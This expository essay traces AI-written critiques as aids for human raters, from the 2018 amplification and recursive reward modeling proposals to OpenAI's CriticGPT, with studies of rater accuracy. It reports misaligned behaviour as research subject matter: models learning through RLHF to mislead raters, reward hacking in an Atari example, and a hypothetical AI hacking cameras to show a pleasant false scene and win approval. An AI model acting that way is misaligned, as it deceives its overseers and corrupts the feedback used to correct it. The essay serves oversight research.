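# AI-written critiques to assist human evaluators, from amplification to CriticGPT

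## Why people who rate AI output need help

AI-written critiques are comments in which a language model points out specific flaws in an answer, usually one that a language model also wrote. Researchers at OpenAI developed them to help the people whose judgments guide the training of AI systems. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes a first experiment, on text summaries. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduces CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that looks for errors in code. Both projects respond to a weakness in how companies turn language models into assistants.

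That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that already writes fluent text produces several answers to the same request, and people compare or score them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which training pushes up for answers people liked and down for answers they disliked. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model for this step because asking a person for every score would cost too much. People judge answers instead of writing ideal ones because judging is usually faster and easier, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on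 CriticGPT, points out.

A rater is someone a developer pays to judge or correct model output for training. The base task is the task whose answers the rater judges, such as summarizing a text or writing code. The verdict is the rater's final judgment, which can be a score, a choice between two answers, or "correct" or "incorrect". A critique points out one or more specific flaws and leaves the verdict to the rater. A rater can agree with every point in a critique and still score the answer wrongly, so a longer list of flaws does not guarantee a better verdict.

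### How a rater's blind spot enters the model

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. Here are a correct version and a faulty one:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # n separate lists

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n                 # n references to one list
```

For n = 3, both versions print as `[[], [], []]`. The difference shows only when someone uses the result. Appending the number 1 to the first inner list gives `[[1], [], []]` with the correct version and `[[1], [1], [1]]` with the faulty one, because all three entries refer to the same list in memory. A rater who runs the function, sees three empty lists and moves on will pass both. (The example is an illustration; the paper does not report a rater who missed this bug.)

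Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R\* is the reward developers want to give, here 1 for correct code and 0 for incorrect code. R^human is the reward an actual rater gives, usually alone and short of time. R^train is the reward model's estimate of R^human, and the only one of the three that the language model is trained on. For the two functions above, R\* is 1 and 0, but the hurried rater's R^human is 1 and 1. If many raters miss the same error, R^train will also be about equal for both functions, and nothing in training will push the model away from the faulty version. If raters also slightly prefer shorter code, training will push the model towards the faulty version. The model will then repeat the error that raters missed whenever a user asks for something similar.

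A single sentence of critique can be enough to help a rater find a fault. The critique in the paper's illustration includes the sentence "This creates multiple references to the same list." Noticing the fault unprompted takes some knowledge of how Python handles lists, but a rater who has read that sentence can check for it by changing one element and printing the result.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider field of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs, even if each one is easy to judge.

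### How well raters do without help

Some of the plainest evidence that raters need help comes from OpenAI's own experiments. In the 2022 study, people wrote summaries with an important but subtle flaw, and raters working alone spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time. Judging one of these summaries takes only about ten minutes. The raters in the CriticGPT study had more experience and far more time. They reported a median of five years with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each answer, with permission to run the code and consult manuals. They still caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the raters' knowledge (such as of particular Python libraries), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. That difficulty limits the result, since the people inserting the bugs had instructions to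 make them subtle. On ordinary material, a second unaided rater did not add much either. When OpenAI had answers that one rater had called "flawless" rated again, the second rater marked them down substantially only 6% of the time.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF itself makes raters worse at their job. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the other, it solved programming problems. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one built from general user preferences. For programming, a pilot had shown that raters tested each program with about 2.4 easy test cases, so the researchers used a simple stand-in for a rater that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

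They then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which answers came from before RLHF and which from after. Thirty-five raters from the freelance platform Upwork had three minutes for each question; ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. They paid raters more for correct verdicts. The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, depending on the setting, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column of the table covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

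| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Incorrect answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. But the faulty programs now tended to pass the three to five tests a rater wrote, and the code was harder to read.

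The increases in the table need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the training setup had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of examples. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. They repaired only the question task with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and switching to a newer language model that could fit it. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. They did not repair the programming task, but found that its setup had truncated around a third of the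 prompts and capped answers at 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. That is a defensible thing to study, but it is far from the "standard, innocuous practices" of the original paper. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Still, the sizes of the increases are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The share of wrong verdicts on answers from before RLHF does not depend on the later training. It was already above 40% for questions and about 31% for programs, though the time limits must account for part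 of this. The repaired run also indirectly supports helping raters, because training made the answers more correct once its judge could see the relevant text.

More recent studies use newer models and mostly find the same weakness, in a milder form. Jain and colleagues had 475 people check single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, and let them use the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was lowest, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%.

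Evaluators' overall accuracy can hide how often they accept faulty output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error when a function's output breaks a stated rule. One assertion in the paper checks a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion skips all pairs with equal values when it should skip only the comparison of an element with itself, so it misses two identical numbers. The programmers recognized correct assertions 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and were equally confident in both cases. Accepting faulty output is the more harmful mistake in training, because the model is then rewarded for it as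 if it were good. Plain-language comments explaining the assertions brought no overall gain, and inaccurate comments could lower accuracy while raising confidence. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is recent evidence about programmers but provides little evidence about the errors of current models.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Across eight datasets of reading, reasoning, factual and deception-detection questions, majority votes of unaided people were right on 49.9% of items and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 68.9%, though the people narrowly beat the model on one of the deception datasets. They were mostly answering the questions themselves, which is harder than judging an answer with its reasoning laid out, so they would probably do better as raters than the 49.9% suggests.

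*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument against dismissing unaided raters. The study collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and transcripts that might contain deception. Committees of three unaided raters scored 62.5%, and the model, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers kept only datasets on which both people and models make mistakes. But the committees were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong, and people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two different models' errors did with each other. Unaided raters therefore miss a lot, but they also catch some problems that an AI rater would miss.

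### Two reasons for wanting help

Researchers in this field want to help raters for two reasons, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other.

The near-term reason is to get cheaper and more accurate labels for today's models. In the experiments above, somebody knew the right answer. Wen and colleagues got their answers for the question task from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, Jain and colleagues from especially careful raters, and McAleese and colleagues from the person who had inserted the bug. People can therefore judge such tasks given enough time, skill or money, and a critique is useful if it brings an ordinary rater closer to that standard with less of these. Critiques also compete with simpler methods. Jain and colleagues gained more than five points without AI help by replacing one person's judgment with a majority vote, and gained even more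 by using an AI rater alone. OpenAI was already beginning to bring similar models into its rating work when it announced CriticGPT.

The long-term reason to help evaluators is so that they can supervise systems more capable than they are. The same announcement describes models that gradually become more knowledgeable than anyone who could give them feedback. At that point, a developer can no longer get a better judgment by hiring an expert and removing the time limit. Proposals such as recursive reward modeling, in which assistants trained on tasks people can judge help them judge harder ones, address this situation. McAleese and colleagues give both reasons. They write that typical people already cannot consistently evaluate the output of large language models without help, and that seasoned experts will "soon" be unable to do so reliably.

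The two reasons set different standards for critiques. To improve today's labels, critiques only need to make verdicts more accurate on average, which a developer can check against known answers. To supervise a more capable system, raters have to tell good critiques from bad ones on questions they could not settle alone. Handing the verdict to an AI rater is less appealing in that case because, as Xu and colleagues note, AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor and may fall for deceptive inputs. OpenAI's 2022 experiment with summaries tested only the easier case. OpenAI acknowledged that the base task was not difficult for people and that its models were no better at it than the raters. Xu and colleagues came closer to the harder case, with a model 19 points ahead of the people, but they also needed known answers to measure the gap.

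## Amplification and recursive reward modeling: the 2018 argument

Two proposals from 2018 address tasks with no known answer to check against. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), from OpenAI, describes iterated amplification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), mainly from DeepMind, describes recursive reward modeling. In both methods, developers train a model in stages, and models trained earlier help the people who supervise each stage. Written critiques grew out of recursive reward modeling, but iterated amplification came first and shows the shared idea more simply.

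Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by the source of the training signal, the information that tells a model how well it is doing. A program can compute the result of a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for an image. But neither a program nor a single person can judge how well a model sets economic policy or manages the security of a large computer network, except perhaps by waiting years to see the results. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". For these tasks, developers usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction, which a system could maximize by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

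### Iterated amplification

In amplification, a person, H, splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, X, and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies working together. They then train X to give the combined answer directly. This makes X a better helper, so the person can repeat the process with harder questions.

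One of the paper's test tasks is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. This one, which we can call σ, rearranges the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The task is to find where a number ends up after applying σ several times. Suppose the person can look up single steps in the table but has time for only two lookups or questions per problem.

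In round one, the person has to find σ²(1), the result of applying σ twice to 1. They look up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 7, and answer 7. X still answers at random, so it doesn't help. The person does the same for many starting numbers and permutations, and the developers train X on the results until it can give two-step answers directly.

In round two, the person must find σ⁴(1). Four lookups would take too long, but they can ask one copy of X for σ²(1), which is 7, and another for σ²(7), which is 8. The person answers 8, which is correct because the full path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8. Training X on answers like this produces a model that can do four steps at once. A third round would reach eight steps and n rounds would reach 2ⁿ, although the person never asks more than two questions.

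An error can also spread in this example. If the second copy of X had answered 5 instead of 8, the person would have had no time to check, and the next version of X would have learned the wrong answer. A 32-step answer depends on sixteen two-step answers. If X got 99% of those right, its errors were independent, and later versions copied the team perfectly, about 85% of 32-step answers would be right. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. At each level of difficulty, the assisted team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because the team needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. They trained on short and long problems together, so X could keep improving at the short ones while it learned the long ones.

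Asking a person to split every question would take too much human time, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. H′ then takes the person's place and works with X to generate most of the training data. H′ needs fewer examples than X would, because it learns only to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep training throughout, since the answers it receives change as X improves.

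### What the algorithmic tests showed

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles, each with up to 64 elements, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The right-hand column of the table shows how many times they consulted this program during training.

| Task | How the program split the question | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation up to 63 times | Do half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
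| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
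| Add up a function's values over all inputs matching a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question but far less expert input. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took only thousands of consultations with the program.

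This tested the worry that training could cycle without progress or collapse, since X learns from a team that includes copies of X. Neither happened. The final model also answers without splitting the question, and may solve it quite differently from the program.

But the tests provide no evidence about people, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The program always split questions sensibly, and simple lookups always returned the truth. Nobody tested whether a person can split an interesting real task, or whether a model can learn the messy way a person would split it. The puzzles also suit the method unusually well, because each subquestion is a smaller version of the original question. In a realistic setting, developers would have to make sure X's training covered every kind of subquestion a person might ask.

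For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues instead offer an argument, which assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. To compare two designs for a public transit system, the person could ask some copies to estimate costs, others to work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly, and others to look for risks. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters. The coordination can be inefficient, because X would still have something better than itself to learn from even if ten copies working together did only 10% better than one. They add that human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and they do not expect these problems among copies trained only to answer the question they are given.

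### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues begin with reward modeling, the approach behind RLHF, in which an agent learns from a reward model's scores. They assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves. The approach runs into trouble when judging is also too hard, for example because the result is in machine code or a new gene will take years to affect an ecosystem.

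The proposed solution, recursive reward modeling, is to train the evaluator's helpers with reward modeling too. A person trains a first agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which can therefore learn a harder task. A₂ then helps train A₃, and so on. An agent can help by providing background information, summarizing a large amount of data, interpreting what is happening inside the new agent, or solving a smaller problem that the person has set.

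The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. An unaided evaluator would have to read every novel in full. Instead, an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each task is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do these tasks, so people can also judge whether the assistant has done them well. In another example, an agent writes research papers and an assistant reviews whether it ran the experiments correctly and reported them accurately.

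According to Leike and colleagues, this works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The list of things to check also has to be complete, because an agent can do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. If no assistant looks for contradictions in the plot, for instance, training will not discourage them. One remedy they suggest is to have one agent propose the list and another critique it by naming what it leaves out.

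In 2018 it was "an important open question" whether errors build up from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues hoped that training could dampen small mistakes, for example by using several assistants or by training agents to look for each other's errors. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, and reward modeling worked at each stage, they could argue that the whole chain was safe, much as in a mathematical proof by induction, because the first agent is trustworthy and each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train another. The person does a smaller share of the judging as the chain grows, so the outcome increasingly depends on whether they are right to trust the assistants.

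### Producing an answer or judging one

In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues tested it, the person and the assistants produce an answer and the next model learns to imitate it. In recursive reward modeling, the next model produces an answer on its own, and the person and the assistants judge it. To write the novel using amplification, the person would plan the book, assign the chapters to copies of the model and combine the results, and the next model would learn to write what this team wrote. With recursive reward modeling, the agent could write the novel in any way that training favored, and the team would only judge its quality.

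Imitation limits the next model to roughly what the team could produce. It also gives the model less incentive to fool the team, because training doesn't reward answers the team would not have given. Training on judgments removes the limit. Leike and colleagues want to allow for solutions like "move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. But an agent trained to seek high scores can also find answers that score well without being good, which Leike and colleagues call possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. They show an Atari example where the learned score kept rising while the real score collapsed. They also concede that imitating a person's reasoning might produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, though perhaps less competitive.

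The boundary between the two methods depends on how the next model learns. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would use the assisted person's judgment as a reward, and Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by calling the version in which the model copies the team's answers "imitative amplification". A critique belongs with recursive reward modeling because it helps someone judge an answer that already exists. Debate, a related 2018 proposal in which two competing models argue in front of a human judge, belongs there for the same reason.

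### What the proposers hoped to guarantee

Christiano and Leike wanted different kinds of assurance, and the difference affects what counts as success for critiques.

In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method should work even in "the least convenient world", as if nature were an adversary. A competitive method should put developers who use it at almost no disadvantage. A scalable method should work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. He hopes that an AI system need never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, though he does not expect any system to perform well in every situation. He argues that observation alone cannot establish security, partly because people can easily be too optimistic about the future, and partly because AI progress may become too fast for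 developers to learn from their mistakes.

A later essay, *My research methodology*, describes how Christiano applies this standard. He proposes a training method, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds even one. He put the chance of ever finding a method that passes this test at 25–50%.

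Christiano tells a story of this kind about amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. An AI learns how the world works by searching through a huge number of models for one that predicts a large collection of videos. The model it finds can also predict events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search is too large for the AI to repeat while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store, so nobody can split it into pieces for assistants. The assistants therefore cannot find out what the AI knows about events off camera. If the AI finds a plan that involves hacking the cameras to show a false but pleasant scene, the person and the assistants will see that scene and approve the plan. Developers who refused to use the AI's model of the world would fall behind those who used it.

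So by his own standard, Christiano had ruled out this whole family of methods as a complete solution. The story does not show that they would fail in practice, and he does not say how likely the story is. He also favored practical work at the same time, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since moved further from helping people judge outputs. It plans to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

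Like Christiano, Leike and colleagues want methods that can scale to superhuman agents without being too expensive. But they aim for a "minimal viable product" and want enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. They present their paper as a set of questions for experiments to answer and warn that it is not a plan guaranteed to succeed. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written after his move to OpenAI, Leike describes an even more modest goal, which is to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. A critic that usually helps would be very useful for this goal but much less useful for Christiano's, since the cases where the critic fails would be enough for a deceptive AI to succeed.

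### Summarizing whole books

A team that Christiano and Leike managed together ran the first large test with language models. Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), published that September, describes versions of GPT-3 trained to summarize entire novels. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

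A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups, typically of ten to thirteen, and the model summarizes each group. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. At each level, raters first write example summaries for the model to imitate. Later, they compare pairs of the model's own summaries, as in ordinary RLHF.

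Raters compare each summary only with the text it summarizes, which is a passage of the book at the bottom level and a set of lower summaries at every level above. They can therefore supervise the summary of a whole book without having read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item. They note that their work fits both 2018 proposals. It is iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and it is recursive reward modeling because the lower summaries help raters judge the higher ones.

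For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

The results for repetition, on which the 2018 argument relies most, were mixed. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, plus the first summary of those summaries, summarized whole books about as well as one trained at every level. This is encouraging because raters did not have to supervise every level. But further training at the higher levels did not help, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries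 at any single step, since they contained the errors from every level below. Wu and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Each improvement to the model changed its lower-level summaries, so the higher levels received summaries unlike those they had been trained on.

An example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can enter a summary. The model saw only a passage in which someone asks the main character for "their hand", and wrote that this was a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A rater at the next level up, who sees only the summary, has no reason to doubt it. Someone could trace the claim back to the original passage, but they would first have to suspect that it was wrong. A chapter summary saves the rater time but doesn't point out possible errors, as a critique is meant to do.

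Wu and colleagues also directly compared imitation with judging, using the lowest-level summaries. A model trained on 5,000 written examples and about 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written examples. With twice as much data, the model trained partly on comparisons was clearly better. Raters also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. These results support Leike's preference for judging, at least once a model's attempts are good enough to be worth comparing.

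### Assisted evaluation in OpenAI's 2022 plan

By August 2022, recursive reward modeling was the basis of OpenAI's "main direction" for supervising tasks that people cannot judge directly. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out three parts of the company's work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. The second is meant to make up for the limits of unaided raters. Without it, the plan warns, models might learn to tell raters what they want to hear.

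The plan describes three assistants that OpenAI had already trained: the book summarizer, a model that browsed the web and provided quotes and links so that raters could check facts, and the critique-writing model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. Critiques are the easiest to apply to other tasks because they can point out flaws in nearly any answer, including a program or a mathematical proof. Chapter summaries help only with long texts, and quotes help mostly with factual claims.

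OpenAI also wrote that it knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working indefinitely. It aimed instead to build AI systems that could take over most alignment research, while people reviewed the results. People's ability to judge this work matters even more under that plan, which relies on alignment research being "substantially easier" to evaluate than to produce. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can check work that experiments or formal proofs can test, but will find conceptual work harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if misaligned.

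### Six premises

None of these works lists every step in the case for written critiques, but together they imply six premises:

1. Unaided raters will fail on harder tasks. For the long-term argument, this has to hold even when developers can pay for experts and give them plenty of time.

2. Help is easier to check than the answer. A rater who cannot tell whether a long program is correct must still be able to tell whether a particular criticism of it is true. Otherwise the critic only gives the rater a second thing to take on trust.

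3. A model that detects a flaw can state it in a form that a person can check. A model might pick out bad answers reliably and still be unable to explain what is wrong with them. Christiano's story about events off camera is an extreme case, in which the AI has the relevant knowledge but the assistants cannot get at it.

4. Critiques make verdicts more accurate. A rater with a critique may still mark down a good answer because of a trivial or invented problem, or pass a bad one because the critic found nothing.

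5. Better verdicts train better models. The improvement has to carry over to the reward model and then survive a training process that rewards any answer the reward model overrates.

6. Developers can repeat the step for stronger models, with assistants that stay trustworthy. Errors must not build up from one stage to the next, and the assistants must not share the blind spots of the models they help to judge or mislead people on purpose. Only the long-term reason for critiques depends on this premise.

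## Why a critique should be easier to check than an answer

The second premise is that deciding whether a critique is valid takes less skill than finding the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) call this a key assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the research paper on OpenAI's experiment with summaries. They define the tasks in terms of a question Q, an answer A and a critique C:

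| Task | Given | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an answer is flawed | Q, A | Yes or no |
| Write a critique | Q, A | C |
| Decide whether a critique is valid and helpful | Q, A, C | Yes or no |

The premise is that people will find the task in the bottom row, checking a critique, easier than the two above it. Alignment researchers often support this with the broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation. But that principle is usually about writing and judging answers, and it can be false in cases where the premise is true.

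### One clause instead of all of them

Saunders and colleagues illustrate the premise with 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A formula contains variables that can be true or false, grouped into clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions, and at least one of them has to hold. The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause. In the paper's example, a model proposes these values:

| a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
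|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | true | false | false | true | false | true |

The critique names one clause that these values do not satisfy, (¬g ∨ f ∨ a). The clause means "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". The model set g to true and both f and a to false, so none of the three conditions holds and the answer is wrong.

Without the critique, a person has to check the clauses until one fails. If the formula has 1,000 clauses, that can mean looking up 3,000 values. Checking the critique means looking up three values, however long the formula is, and confirming that the clause is in the formula. But this works only for showing that an answer is wrong. If the named clause is satisfied, the person has learned nothing about the other 999.

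The puzzle illustrates the premise but is not evidence for it, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which critiques are easier to judge than answers. Even among these puzzles, how much easier the critique is to check varies. In another, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, and the critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. This is easy to confirm because 5 + 9 = 14 and the two zeros in the next column cannot produce a carry. But in 899,999 + 100,001, the sixth digit depends on a carry that passes through all five columns to its right, so a person checking a critique of that digit would have to redo the whole sum.

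### The analogy with complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues also justify critiques with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the computing time they require grows with their size. The analogy comes from the 2018 proposal for debate. It treats a person as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n². It treats a model as a program with unlimited computing time. Each training method then corresponds to a class of problems the person can get the model to solve reliably.

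1. If the model imitates the person, the person has to solve the problem first. This limits the model to P, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

2. If the person judges the model's answers, the model can find a solution that the person could only check. This reaches NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that the person can check, and its mirror image co-NP, where every "no" has one. For 3-SAT, a set of values that satisfies the formula is such a proof.

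3. If a trained critic helps the person judge, the method reaches the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. Here the model can solve problems of the form "there is an answer to which no valid critique exists". With V(Q, A, C) = 1 when the person finds a critique valid, this is ∃A ∀C: V(Q, A, C) = 0.

A small program shows what the third step adds. Suppose the task is to write a Java function that averages two 32-bit whole numbers, and a model proposes `(a + b) / 2`. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quintillion, which is too many to test. A critic points out that when a and b are both 2,000,000,000, the function returns −147,483,648, because the sum exceeds the largest number this type can hold and wraps around to a negative one. The rater can confirm this by running the function once. If a perfect critic could not name a failing pair, the rater could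 conclude that none exists without testing any.

Critiques of critiques would reach the third level, and each further layer would add another level. There are two ways to use a single layer of critiques. In a two-step debate, the person judges only the critique, and the answer counts as bad if the critique is valid. In recursive reward modeling, the person also judges the answer, with the critic's help.

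All of this assumes a person who applies V correctly every time, without getting tired or being swayed by confident wording. It also assumes an optimal critic, one that finds a valid critique whenever one exists and can state it briefly. It is widely believed but unproven that each level contains harder problems than the one below. The theory describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether fifty minutes is long enough to check a particular program.

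When a trained model finds no valid critique, one may still exist. The model can do only a limited amount of computation and has learned from a finite set of examples, so the analogy proves nothing about how well it will work. Saunders and colleagues ran a rough test of two-step debate, using pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries. A model generated critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful a person would find them, and the researchers used these estimates to choose the better summary. Generating more critiques improved the choice, but accuracy leveled off below that of a model that judged the summaries directly. The estimates may have favored nitpicks over serious flaws, and a person might have weighed the critiques better.

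### Is evaluation easier in practice?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike makes the broader case that judging work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play as well, and shoppers can compare phones that they could not build. He also cites the machine learning conference NeurIPS. A paper there takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the reviewers found the flaws.

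Leike also gives counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else's is genuine. A forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, gives a more extreme one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general reason why checking can be harder. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check another answer by comparing the two. If it has many, a writer can choose an easy one, but a judge must evaluate whatever answer they receive.

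A commenter on the forum post replies that a rater can send back any program that won't clearly stop. The same commenter argues that critiques make the rater's job easier, because confirming a correct report of a security hole is much easier than establishing that the code has none. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behavior, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone had explained it. Another participant objects that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common, because if nobody can verify that a hole exists, nobody learns that they missed it. This is a fair objection to relying on anecdotes, but with software, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

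An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) matches the theory. Small language models learned to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, without learning to produce one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems. They graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had gotten right, which shows only that they did better than approving every step, since a model that approved everything would score the same at grading as at solving.

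Other results suggest that checking can be harder than answering. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that models often produce a correct answer that automatic checkers then fail to identify. (*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses "generation-verification gap" for the opposite pattern, in which models verify better than they generate.) The checker's knowledge can matter too. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), stronger checkers were better at detecting errors on open-ended trivia questions, although on a multiple-choice knowledge test a model of the same size but from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. By analogy, a rater who lacks the relevant facts may not be able to check even a one-sentence critique unless it comes with a source.

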